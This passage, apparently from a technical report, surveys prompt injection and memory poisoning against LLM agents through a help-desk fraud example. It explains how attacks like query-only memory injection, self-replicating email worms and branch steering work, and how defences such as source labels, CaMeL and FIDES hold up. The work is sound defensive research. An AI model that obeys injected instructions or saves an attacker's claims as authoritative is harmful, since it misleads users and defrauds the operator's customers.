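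On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims became memories that implied too much authority. The rate is this low mainly because the models left out 74% of the claims. About two thirds of the claims they saved had gained authority. Claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in the other one the model saved none of the unauthorised claims.

These histories recorded each speaker's role, so separate roles are not enough to preserve the source of each statement. Dabirsiaghi's rate of zero concerned approval of a suspicious command, and a model may be less careful about the source of an ordinary claim, such as where a user lives or which account a courier uses.

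A saved claim can gain even more authority when the service retrieves it. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the fraudster's request would appear where the operator's instructions belong. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it searches for them.

Attacks entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Of the saved attacks, 17% later influenced OpenClaw and 65% influenced Hermes. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Automatic loading probably explains much of the difference, but Hermes also saves new material more readily.

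### Effects on later tasks

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single hostile tool result through later tasks. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Each task began with a new prompt and whatever the memory system retrieved, so the attack could affect later tasks only through memory. They had another model improve the attack for each system, using feedback from trial runs. The table shows what happened after the attack appeared in the first task.

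| Memory system | Attack entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Same, with improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Four of the systems saved the attack almost every time and differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti stores complete episodes but returns extracted facts, which can omit the hostile instruction. The improved attack on Mem0 worked in 9.7% of the tasks in which the agent first read it and more than twice as often in later tasks, so a test that ended with the first task would have missed most of the damage.

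Ordinary use weakens the effect. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, agents carried out the attack in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never when they used Letta. But with Memora, which had the highest rate, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

Users may not notice when an agent follows an attacker's rule saved in its memory. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model. After an agent had saved an attacker's rule from outside material, they removed the hostile text, started a new session and assigned a legitimate task. The agent followed the rule in 59% to 76% of these tasks. On average, it followed the rule, completed the work and showed no unusual behaviour in 56% of them. These rates exclude attempts in which the agent did not save the rule, and the first task explicitly asked the agent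 to adopt a working convention, so the rates don't measure how often a hostile text would succeed in general.

### Attacks through ordinary questions and deployed products

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory by asking it questions, without planting a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced one such attack, MINJA. The attacker adds hints to these questions, leading the agent to write reasoning steps that connect a topic the victim will ask about with the attacker's target. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the hints until the agent produces those steps without them. The resulting memories look like records of ordinary questions, with the harmful connection in the agent's own reasoning. These memories can affect another customer only if customers share the agent's memory.

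Attacks on deployed products have also succeeded. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated that text in an email's subject line could make Google's Gemini assistant send the subject of another email to an outside server. Dash and colleagues cite memory poisoning incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 prompt injection incidents against a range of products, but only two involved an injected prompt that itself set up a channel for the attacker to send further commands.

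### From one agent to another

If the clerk's assistant passes its summary to an agent that pays bills, the fraudster's request looks like a colleague's completed work. Codex encourages this with a preface to the summary, which attributes the summary to another model and instructs the next model to build on that work.

Early studies showed that an injected instruction can also copy itself. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) spread self-replicating prompts between agents, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Marking messages from other agents reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards.

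The Morris II study used email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve it when writing replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. Across a chain of 20 assistants, the injected instruction kept copying itself and adding private data nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one setup, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an outbreak grows only if each infected assistant writes, on average, more than five messages to uninfected assistants. The study showed that such an outbreak is possible, but not that one has occurred on public email systems.

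Those models are now old, and newer work has moved from email to agents that can edit files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) shows worms spreading between different agent programs through files that the agents save and later reload. *AgentWorm* (2026) exploits configuration files that have the authority of a system prompt. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes in a six-agent system and reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% with four design changes.

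### The cost of deleting one letter

If the clerk discovers the fraud on Friday, the obvious response is to delete the letter from the history. The server must then reprocess everything after the letter, because prefix caching lets it reuse stored computation only up to the first change. OpenAI therefore advises developers to add new messages at the end and not to rewrite earlier ones.

On most of OpenAI's current models, reading cached text costs 0.1 times the normal input price, and writing new text to the cache costs 1.25 times. Suppose the conversation has 100,000 tokens: 20,000 before the letter, 1,000 in the letter and 79,000 after it. Without any deletion, reading the history on the next call costs as much as 10,000 normal tokens. After the deletion it costs

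0.1 × 20,000 + 1.25 × 79,000 = 100,750,

or about ten times as much. This assumes that the server can reuse everything before the letter; otherwise the cost is higher. In general, if R tokens follow a letter of m tokens, deleting the letter adds 1.15R − 0.1m to the cost of the next call.

The operator pays this cost only once, because later calls can reuse the corrected history. It is small compared with a fraudulent payment, but still discourages routine cleaning. Adding a warning at the end costs much less but leaves the letter in every prompt. Summarising the conversation is also cheapest while the full history, including the letter, is in the cache.

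Rewinding the conversation to Monday morning costs less than either keeping or deleting the letter, because the first 20,000 tokens may still be in the cache. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic recommends this kind of rewind for abandoning unwanted work. But the clerk loses the other 79,000 tokens of conversation, most of which may be harmless.

### Why deletion does not undo later answers

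Let H be the history before the letter, m the letter, q the clerk's next question and r the assistant's answer. The stored history is H‖m‖q‖r. Deleting the letter leaves H‖q‖r, but the model wrote r after reading m. Rushby's deletion test, applied to repair, requires the result to match a run in which the fraudster never sent the letter. The operator therefore has to run the model again on H‖q and replace r with the new answer, then regenerate every later answer, summary or memory that depended on the letter.

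*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that recorded the wrong label for a button on a web page, then used that record to write a second memory and a short answer. Deleting all three memories did not produce the right answer. The successful method also identified the steps that depended on the error, read the page again and rebuilt the memories.

Copies make hostile entries harder to find. With Yang and colleagues' improved attacks, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved hostile material retrieved a copy that the system had written after the original attack. Deleting only the original entries would have left those copies in place. Running the model again also won't recover the money if the assistant has already paid a fraudster.

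### Source labels

The most selective remedy is to store each claim with a label naming its source, and to keep that label through every summary. Zhan and colleagues tested versions of this by giving models that can take actions a saved claim and a task that encouraged them to use it. Without source information, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced this to 40.5%, while a separate label stating what the claim could authorise reduced it to 5.8%. Using both reduced it to 2.7%.

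In a complete test, one model assigned the labels automatically and another wrote the memories and acted on them. Prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful legitimate actions went from 139 to 140. The labels worked well against plausible claims from the wrong source, but the test does not show how well they would work against text written to mislead the labelling model. The acting model also had to follow the labels, and GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases when it had a correct label but no source in the text.

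Labels have to be specific to be useful. When the researchers gave every memory the lowest authority in the conversation, prohibited actions fell to 5.1%, but legitimate actions fell too. Under that rule, one suspicious letter would stop the assistant from acting on anything the clerk had said that week. Even with good labels, the assistant could not act on a genuine change of account until someone with authority confirmed it.

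For summaries, Dabirsiaghi recommends altering any speaker labels in text from outside sources before joining the messages. A further check compares each instruction a summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who imitates the user's wording.

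### Approval and expiry

A service could require approval before saving anything to memory. An automatic filter is weak protection, because a false account number can look like ordinary business information. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection detectors. The best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled normal content. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters also perform much worse when the harm comes from several records together or appears only in a particular later situation.

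A system can require a person to approve what an agent saves to memory, but a casual "yes" is not enough. In one of Dash and colleagues' attacks, hostile text told the agent to save an instruction once the user agreed to something, and this worked in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. The person approving should therefore see the exact text to be saved and where it came from. Frequent approvals take time, and the agent won't remember useful preferences that nobody approves.

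Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a supplier's temporary payment instruction, valid until 30 June. The agent saves the account details without the date, then sends a payment to the obsolete account on 13 July. Ordinary software should store the date separately so that a summary cannot drop it. A memory based on several others should expire when the first of them does, or copying could keep an instruction in use past its expiry date. Expiry cannot prevent a fraudulent payment on the first day, and it removes lasting facts, such as a customer's need for step-free delivery, unless someone renews them.

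### Rollback and selective cleaning

If the service keeps dated backups of its memory, the operator can restore the last one from before the letter arrived. This removes everything in that memory derived from the letter, but also every legitimate preference saved since. The operator needs to know when the letter arrived and also has to restore any other stores that received copies of the derived material.

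Selective cleaning tries to keep the legitimate material. Chen and colleagues tested it in 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, agents removed the hostile content in 86.3% of cases, preserved all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Even with the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), the success rate was 93% on OpenClaw and 24% on Hermes.

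Automatic searches work best when hostile entries are rare. *MemAudit* (2026) stopped its test attack when 15% of memories were hostile but failed at 24%, because the hostile entries then supported one another. *memorywire* (2026) found that source records and rollback worked far better than scanning the text for signs of an attack. No automatic method short of wiping the memory could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise true and useful memory. The system sets such entries aside for a person to review, and the agent has to work without them until then.

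### Fresh sessions

Starting a new conversation removes the letter from the history but not from long-term memory. Wang and colleagues' agents followed the attackers' rules in new sessions, after the hostile text was gone. To keep out the injected instruction, a new session therefore has to start with a clean long-term memory or none.

Starting a new conversation with a summary of the old one can bring the false instruction back and still lose useful details. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude compressed 2,000 facts about medicines to about one thirty-seventh of their original length. It could then answer only eight of 20 test questions, though it acknowledged that it could not answer the other 12. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines a related loss, in which summaries omit the user's restrictions.

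The help desk can limit both problems by keeping orders, addresses and approved payment details in an ordinary database. A new session can then load the current record for the clerk's case without reading the old conversation. It won't have the informal context, such as why a customer was upset or which solutions the customer had rejected, so the clerk may have to explain that again.

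## Designs that keep messages apart

An operator can limit in advance which messages can influence one another, rather than repair a conversation after a hostile message arrives. Some designs rely on the model to respect the boundaries between messages, while others enforce them with ordinary software, which applies the same rule regardless of a message's content.

### Asking the model to respect the boundary

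The simplest designs change only the prompt. Two examples are spotlighting, one of the defences in the LLMail-Inject contest, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the trusted request after the untrusted text.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions. An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). Typically, the operator's system message outranks the user's message, which outranks documents and tool results. Some training methods also add a learned signal to each token to mark its priority level. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

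A ranking can protect the help desk's instructions from incoming mail, but it does not separate one customer from another, because the sofa buyer's mail and the fraudster's mail rank equally. It also applies only when instructions conflict, and a demand that every answer end with a payment link does not conflict with the operator's instructions unless they include a rule about links.

These defences often work well against a fixed set of attacks but fail against an attacker who adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection or harmful requests. Its automated attacks repeatedly tried a text against the defence and used the result to improve it. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

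Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading data that may contain attacks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. They got past three of the four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

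The researchers' attacks used a lot of computation, and those against detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which a help desk customer would not see. But in a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios.

A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, and anyone can send the help desk a hundred emails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In coding tasks, attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

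### One call for each message

The simplest boundary that software can enforce is to give each message its own call. For the five mails from the earlier batch, the help desk's program would do the following:

1. It identifies the sender of mail i and loads only that customer's records.
2. It builds the prompt P‖qᵢ, using the same shared instructions P for every mail.
3. It sends the prompt to the model and receives the answer rᵢ.
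4. It checks the format of rᵢ and sends it to the customer from step 1.

The fraudster can still write "end every answer with this link", but the call produces only one answer, which goes back to the fraudster. The other four prompts do not include the demand, so no wording can make it affect them. This protection holds only if the calls share no other state, so the cache salts and ownership checks described earlier are still necessary.

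Some existing tools process each item separately. *LCM* (2026) describes a tool that reads a file of items and makes an independent call for each, running 16 at a time by default. The calls have no access to tools. Software checks each answer against a required format and retries the item if the answer doesn't match. BlendSQL, a program for querying databases with language models, used to put five values in each prompt and ask for the answers separated by semicolons, according to *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). *Play by the Type Rules* (2025) describes a version that processes each value separately and uses a prefix cache for the shared instructions.

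Separate calls do not protect other customers if the model has tools that can reach everyone's records. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how a customer could persuade a furniture retailer's poorly built chatbot to return someone else's order. The tools therefore need the same customer identity check as stored sessions.

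The fraudster might still talk the model into an undeserved refund on their own order. The help desk can reduce this risk by letting the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and having software check the conditions for each one, such as whether the lamp is still within its return period. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest removing the customer's message before the model writes its reply. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model presents the price.

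### Reading each message alone and combining restricted fields

Sometimes the help desk needs a result based on many mails, such as a daily report of which products arrive damaged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a map-reduce pattern for this. A separate call reads each mail (the "map" step), and the system then combines the results without passing on the mails (the "reduce" step).

For the daily report, each call could return a product code from the shop's catalogue, a subject from a list of eight, and yes or no for damage. Software would reject any other output, then count the damaged items for each product. If the fraudster's mail tells the model to report every table as damaged, the call can still return only one product code and one "yes", which adds one false complaint to the report. The fraudster could have done that just as easily by lying about damage.

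The reduce step must also limit the effect of each result. If k of n mails are hostile and each receives an urgency score between 0 and M, they can change the average score by at most

kM/n.

With 200 emails and scores from 0 to 10, one hostile email can move the average by at most 0.05. If the model may return any number, one email can move the average by any amount. A fraudster can also send many emails, so the software should count customers or orders instead of messages.

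A language model can perform the reduce step if the fields are too restricted to carry an instruction. A yes-or-no field holds one bit of information, a choice from eight subjects holds three bits, and an eight-digit order number holds about 27. A free-text field of 200 characters can hold more than 1,300 bits, enough for "tell every customer to pay here". If the map step returns a free-text summary of each mail, the hostile instruction can pass through it into the reduce step, which combines data from all the mails. Checking that the field contains valid text does not prevent this, because an instruction is valid text.

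*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) develops this idea for agents. A model that reads untrusted data may pass only selected types of data to a model that can act, and the provider's structured-output feature enforces the types. Some useful fields are hard to restrict this much. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting unfamiliar code into a strict description with method names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but this protection is weaker than that of a yes-or-no field.

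### A planner that never sees raw mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing tasks that require a series of actions between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them under names such as $order, so the privileged model can use a value without seeing it.

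If a clerk at the furniture shop asks the assistant to tell the sender of the newest mail when their order will arrive, the planner writes these steps:

1. Fetch the newest mail and store it as $mail.
2. Have the quarantined reader find the order number in $mail and store it as $order.
3. Look up the delivery date for $order and store it as $date.
4. Send $date to the sender of $mail.

The planner finishes this list before any model reads the mail. If the sender demands a refund, the pipeline does not issue one, because the plan contains no refund step and the reader cannot add one. The reader should still receive only one mail per call, because a reader without tools can mix up five customers' answers as easily as any other model.

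A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it, so data can leak even when all four steps run as planned. The fraudster can get the reader to return the sofa buyer's order number, perhaps just by writing that number in the mail. Step 3 then looks up the sofa buyer's delivery date, and step 4 sends it to the fraudster.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw in the original proposal. In the article's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of a similar leak, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. To stop such leaks, the software has to track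 where each value came from and who may see it.

### The rule for combining labels

Information-flow labels can record whether data is trusted (its integrity) and who may read it (its confidentiality). An output inherits labels from all its inputs, so it is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express this with an operation called a join. If a model produces z from x₁ to xₙ, and R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then

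R(z) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ),

and z is trusted only if every input is trusted. They also describe a more detailed integrity label, the set W(x) of people who could have influenced x. These sets grow as the software combines data:

W(z) = W(x₁) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ).

The table applies the rule to the batch of five mails. Four customers wrote through their accounts, and the help desk trusts their requests. The fraudster's mail, Q3, came from an unverified address. "Staff" means help desk employees who may read mail for both firms.

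| Text | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instructions | Trusted | Staff and all five customers |
| Q1, sofa delivery | Trusted | Staff and customer 1 |
| Q2, baggage allowance | Trusted | Staff and customer 2 |
| Q3, table | Untrusted | Staff and customer 3 |
| Q4, lamp refund | Trusted | Staff and customer 4 |
| Q5, flight change | Trusted | Staff and customer 5 |
| Each of the five answers | Untrusted | Staff |

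Any part of the prompt could have influenced any answer, so all five answers get the same label. If untrusted text must not lead to a refund or a changed booking, the software has to block the actions in A4 and A5, even though both customers had logged in. Q3 causes this even if the model ignores the fraudster's demand, and an innocent email from an unverified address would have the same effect.

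Removing Q3 makes the answers trusted again, but still only staff may read them. A policy that lets customers control only their own orders would still block the lamp refund, because the more detailed label lists customers 1, 2 and 5 among those who could have influenced A4.

When Q4 has its own call, only staff and customer 4 may read the answer, and only the operator and customer 4 influenced it. The help desk can then send the answer and consider the refund. Costa and colleagues mention research on less strict labelling, which identifies the inputs that mattered to an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. For A4, this would mean running the model again on P and Q4, the separate call that batching was meant to avoid.

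Labels also fix the leak in the delivery-date plan. Only staff and the sofa buyer may read the sofa buyer's record, and only staff and the fraudster may read the fraudster's mail. Only staff may read a date that depends on both, so the software refuses to send it to the fraudster. If the sofa buyer asks about their own order, they may read both the record and the mail, so the software sends the reply.

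### CaMeL and FIDES

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL in 2025. Its planner writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tracks which values depend on which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses that record to allow or deny each tool call. If the plan sends a message to an address that came from an untrusted email, the policy can block the call or require the user's approval.

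FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without affecting the conversation's label. It can also read the data, but then the conversation takes on the stricter label, which may block later actions.

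FIDES can reveal a small part of the hidden data more safely. The planner could query a quarantined model about whether an email requests a cancellation and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer's label marks it as untrusted but limited to one bit, and a policy may let the planner use the answer to choose the next step. The order number stays in a variable, so any instruction attached to it never reaches the planner.

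Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because its planner could open untrusted variables and act on them. With checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, but both completed fewer legitimate tasks, as the table shows.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
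|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, FIDES with checks completed 50%, and the ordinary agent with checks completed 42%. Many banking tasks failed because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A better model helped with other tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES led the ordinary agent with checks by 16 percentage points, up from 8 with GPT-4o.

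No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A help desk doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, so it should treat all outside text as untrusted unless it has a reason to trust it. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, so one forgotten label can leave the system open to attack. A clerk who pastes a customer's letter into a request also leaves it open, because the system treats everything the clerk enters as trusted.

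Results for CaMeL vary more. Narisetty and colleagues report that in its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack within the designers' threat model succeeded. In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL also stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.4% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that, without an attack, it completed 40.4% of tasks, compared with 87.0% for an undefended agent. Different models and adaptations of the code may explain much of this variation, so an operator should measure the drop in task completion on its own tasks.

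### Newer versions

Much of the lost utility comes from planning without access to the security rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planner the current labels and the policy for each tool. The planner can then avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. Using o3-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

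Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten changes to an order, a clerk can read and endorse it once, and the agent can then make all ten changes. With fewer requests, a tired clerk is less likely to approve everything without reading it. However, endorsing the email also endorses any instruction the clerk overlooked, such as one in tiny or white text.

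Other successors extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to systems of cooperating agents, where one agent's output may carry an attack to another. CaMeLoT adds checks on the plan before it runs. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that plans written in advance work poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent must keep revising its strategy as results come in. It describes designs that give the planner a restricted version of the untrusted information, which loses some useful detail.

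Researchers have tested these software-enforced designs much less against adaptive attacks than the model-based ones. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test with Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks on a small Qwen model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack written to make Progent grant extra permissions succeeded 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single handwritten attack on a weak model, and the attack's milder wording may also have made the model less likely to obey it. A stronger attack could succeed more often.

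Software can also leak information through its choice of actions. If the help desk's assistant sends a standard apology only when a private file records that a customer is under investigation for fraud, the apology reveals the investigation without quoting the file. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent such leaks, because full non-interference would block too many useful actions. They guarantee a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers the data an action contains but not what an observer can infer from the action itself. CaMeL's designers demonstrated similar leaks in their own system, including one in which an attacker deliberately causes an error. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes further gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels.

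### Wrong answers from isolated messages

Keeping a message apart from others does not make the model's answer to it correct. The model may misread a delivery date, or a customer may lie. A malicious email can also make the quarantined reader return a false value that the plan then uses.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, use the term "branch steering" for one form of this attack. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can design an advertisement to look like a cookie notice. The model that reads the screen then reports a notice, and the agent follows the planned branch and clicks the advertisement, which leads to the attacker's website. The fixed plan could not prevent this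 attack. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a computer-use benchmark.

The help desk faces the same problem if its plan is to send a replacement whenever an email reports a broken lamp. The fraudster only has to make the reader answer "yes". The shop could require a photograph or a return first, as it would to guard against customers who lie to a human clerk. Labels show that the "yes" came from the customer alone, but not whether it is true.

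A policy can also allow an action that the model chose for a poor reason. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the model to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions. The model decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading them. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the change broke no rule because the model had used only trusted data.

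None of these designs reliably protects a person from false text. A hostile email can make the reader produce an empty or misleading summary, and a clerk may act on it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left this kind of harm out of scope.

### Tasks that need several messages

Some tasks cannot be done one message at a time. To find duplicate complaints, for example, the help desk has to compare mails. It can often do this by comparing only restricted fields. A separate call extracts the order number, product and type of fault from each mail, and ordinary software looks for matches. This method misses duplicates when a customer leaves out the order number or describes the fault differently.

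For those cases, a model can compare two mails at a time and return only yes or no. With n mails, this takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or 4,950 for 100 mails, so the software should first rule out pairs that clearly differ. A hostile mail appears in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs and cannot affect the others. But if the software groups all mails linked by a chain of matches, a hostile mail that seems to match everything can put all 100 in one group, so the software should require every pair in a group to match. Only staff should see the results, since telling one customer that their complaint duplicates another's would reveal that the other complaint exists.

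Summarising a thread is harder to divide into separate calls because later messages may correct earlier ones. For example, a clerk may need to understand nine messages between a customer, a courier and the shop. One call can read the whole thread if the clerk may read all of it. The call should have no tools, and the program should display the summary without active links or images, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that these can send private data to an attacker. The summary has the lowest integrity of any message in the thread, so no agent may change the courier's bank account because the summary mentions a new one.

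If the shop needs more protection, it can use a method that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for comparing job candidates. A planner writes a template with blanks, and separate readers fill each blank from one document. For the thread, the template could include the promised delivery date, the courier's latest status and whether the customer wants a refund. Each message could then affect only its own blanks. The template would leave out anything its designer had not expected, such as the customer's explanation that the sofa has to arrive before a relative comes home from hospital.

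## What separation costs and what exposure it removes

Giving each message its own call means repeating the shared instructions, which batch prompting was originally meant to avoid. Prefix caching has weakened this reason for batching, because providers charge much less for text already in their cache.

### One batch or ten calls

Let P now be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, and suppose there are n messages of m tokens each. Writing text to the cache costs w times the normal input price, and reading it back costs r times that price. In units of one normal input token, the input costs are:

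- P + nm for one batch without caching
- n(P + m) for separate calls without caching
- wP + (n − 1)rP + nm for separate calls with caching, where the first call writes the instructions and the others read them.

Suppose the help desk has 4,000 tokens of instructions and ten mails of 300 tokens, with w = 1.25 and r = 0.1. The batch costs 7,000 tokens. Separate calls cost 43,000 without caching and 11,600 with it. If an earlier call has cached the instructions (a "warm" cache), the separate calls cost 7,000 and the batch costs 3,400.

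Cache reads cost even less on some newer models. The table shows the same calculations using the late 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *context cache overview*.

| Model | w | r | Ten calls, empty cache | Ten calls, warm cache | One batch, warm cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 1.25 | 0.1 | 11,600 | 7,000 | 3,400 |
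| Gemini on Google Cloud | 1 | 0.1 | 10,600 | 7,000 | 3,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.25 | 0.05 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 8,900 | 4,000 | 3,100 |

With a warm cache, separate calls cost (n − 1)rP more than a batch, which is less than rP per message for any batch size. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so separating the ten mails adds about 0.07 cents per mail, or $72 for 100,000 mails.

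Counting output makes the relative difference smaller. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the Claude and GPT models in the table, so ten answers of 200 tokens cost as much as 10,000 input tokens. On Opus 5.5 with a warm cache, the total cost is equivalent to 13,200 input tokens for the batch and 15,000 for separate calls, which is 14% more.

This assumes that batched and separate calls produce equally long answers. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that two reasoning models wrote less reasoning per question as more questions shared a prompt. If a separate call leads to 100 extra reasoning tokens per mail, those tokens cost as much as 500 input tokens, nearly three times the cost of repeating the cached instructions. An operator should therefore compare the total cost of input and output, including reasoning tokens.

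Very large batches also have drawbacks. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) increased the batch size from 1 to 64 on three Qwen3 models. Accuracy eventually fell sharply, and some of the largest batches produced repetitive or malformed output, which raised the cost.

### When caching saves nothing

Providers only cache a prefix if it reaches a minimum length, which is 512 tokens on the Claude models in the table and 1,024 on GPT-5.6 and later. On the older Claude Haiku 4.5 it is 4,096, so the help desk's instructions would be slightly too short to cache. Anthropic's service would return no error, and the ten calls would be billed for the full 43,000 tokens.

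It can be cheaper to lengthen short instructions. OpenAI gives a formula for instructions of L tokens, a minimum of M and N requests. Extending the instructions to the minimum saves money if

L > M(r + (w − r)/N).

Suppose a provider caches only prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens, and charges 1.25 times the base input price for cache writes and 0.1 times for cache reads. Over ten requests, with one write and nine reads, padding a shorter prefix to 1,024 tokens costs less than sending it uncached if the prefix has at least 221 tokens. An operator with 300 tokens of instructions could add useful examples until they reach 1,024 and pay less in total.

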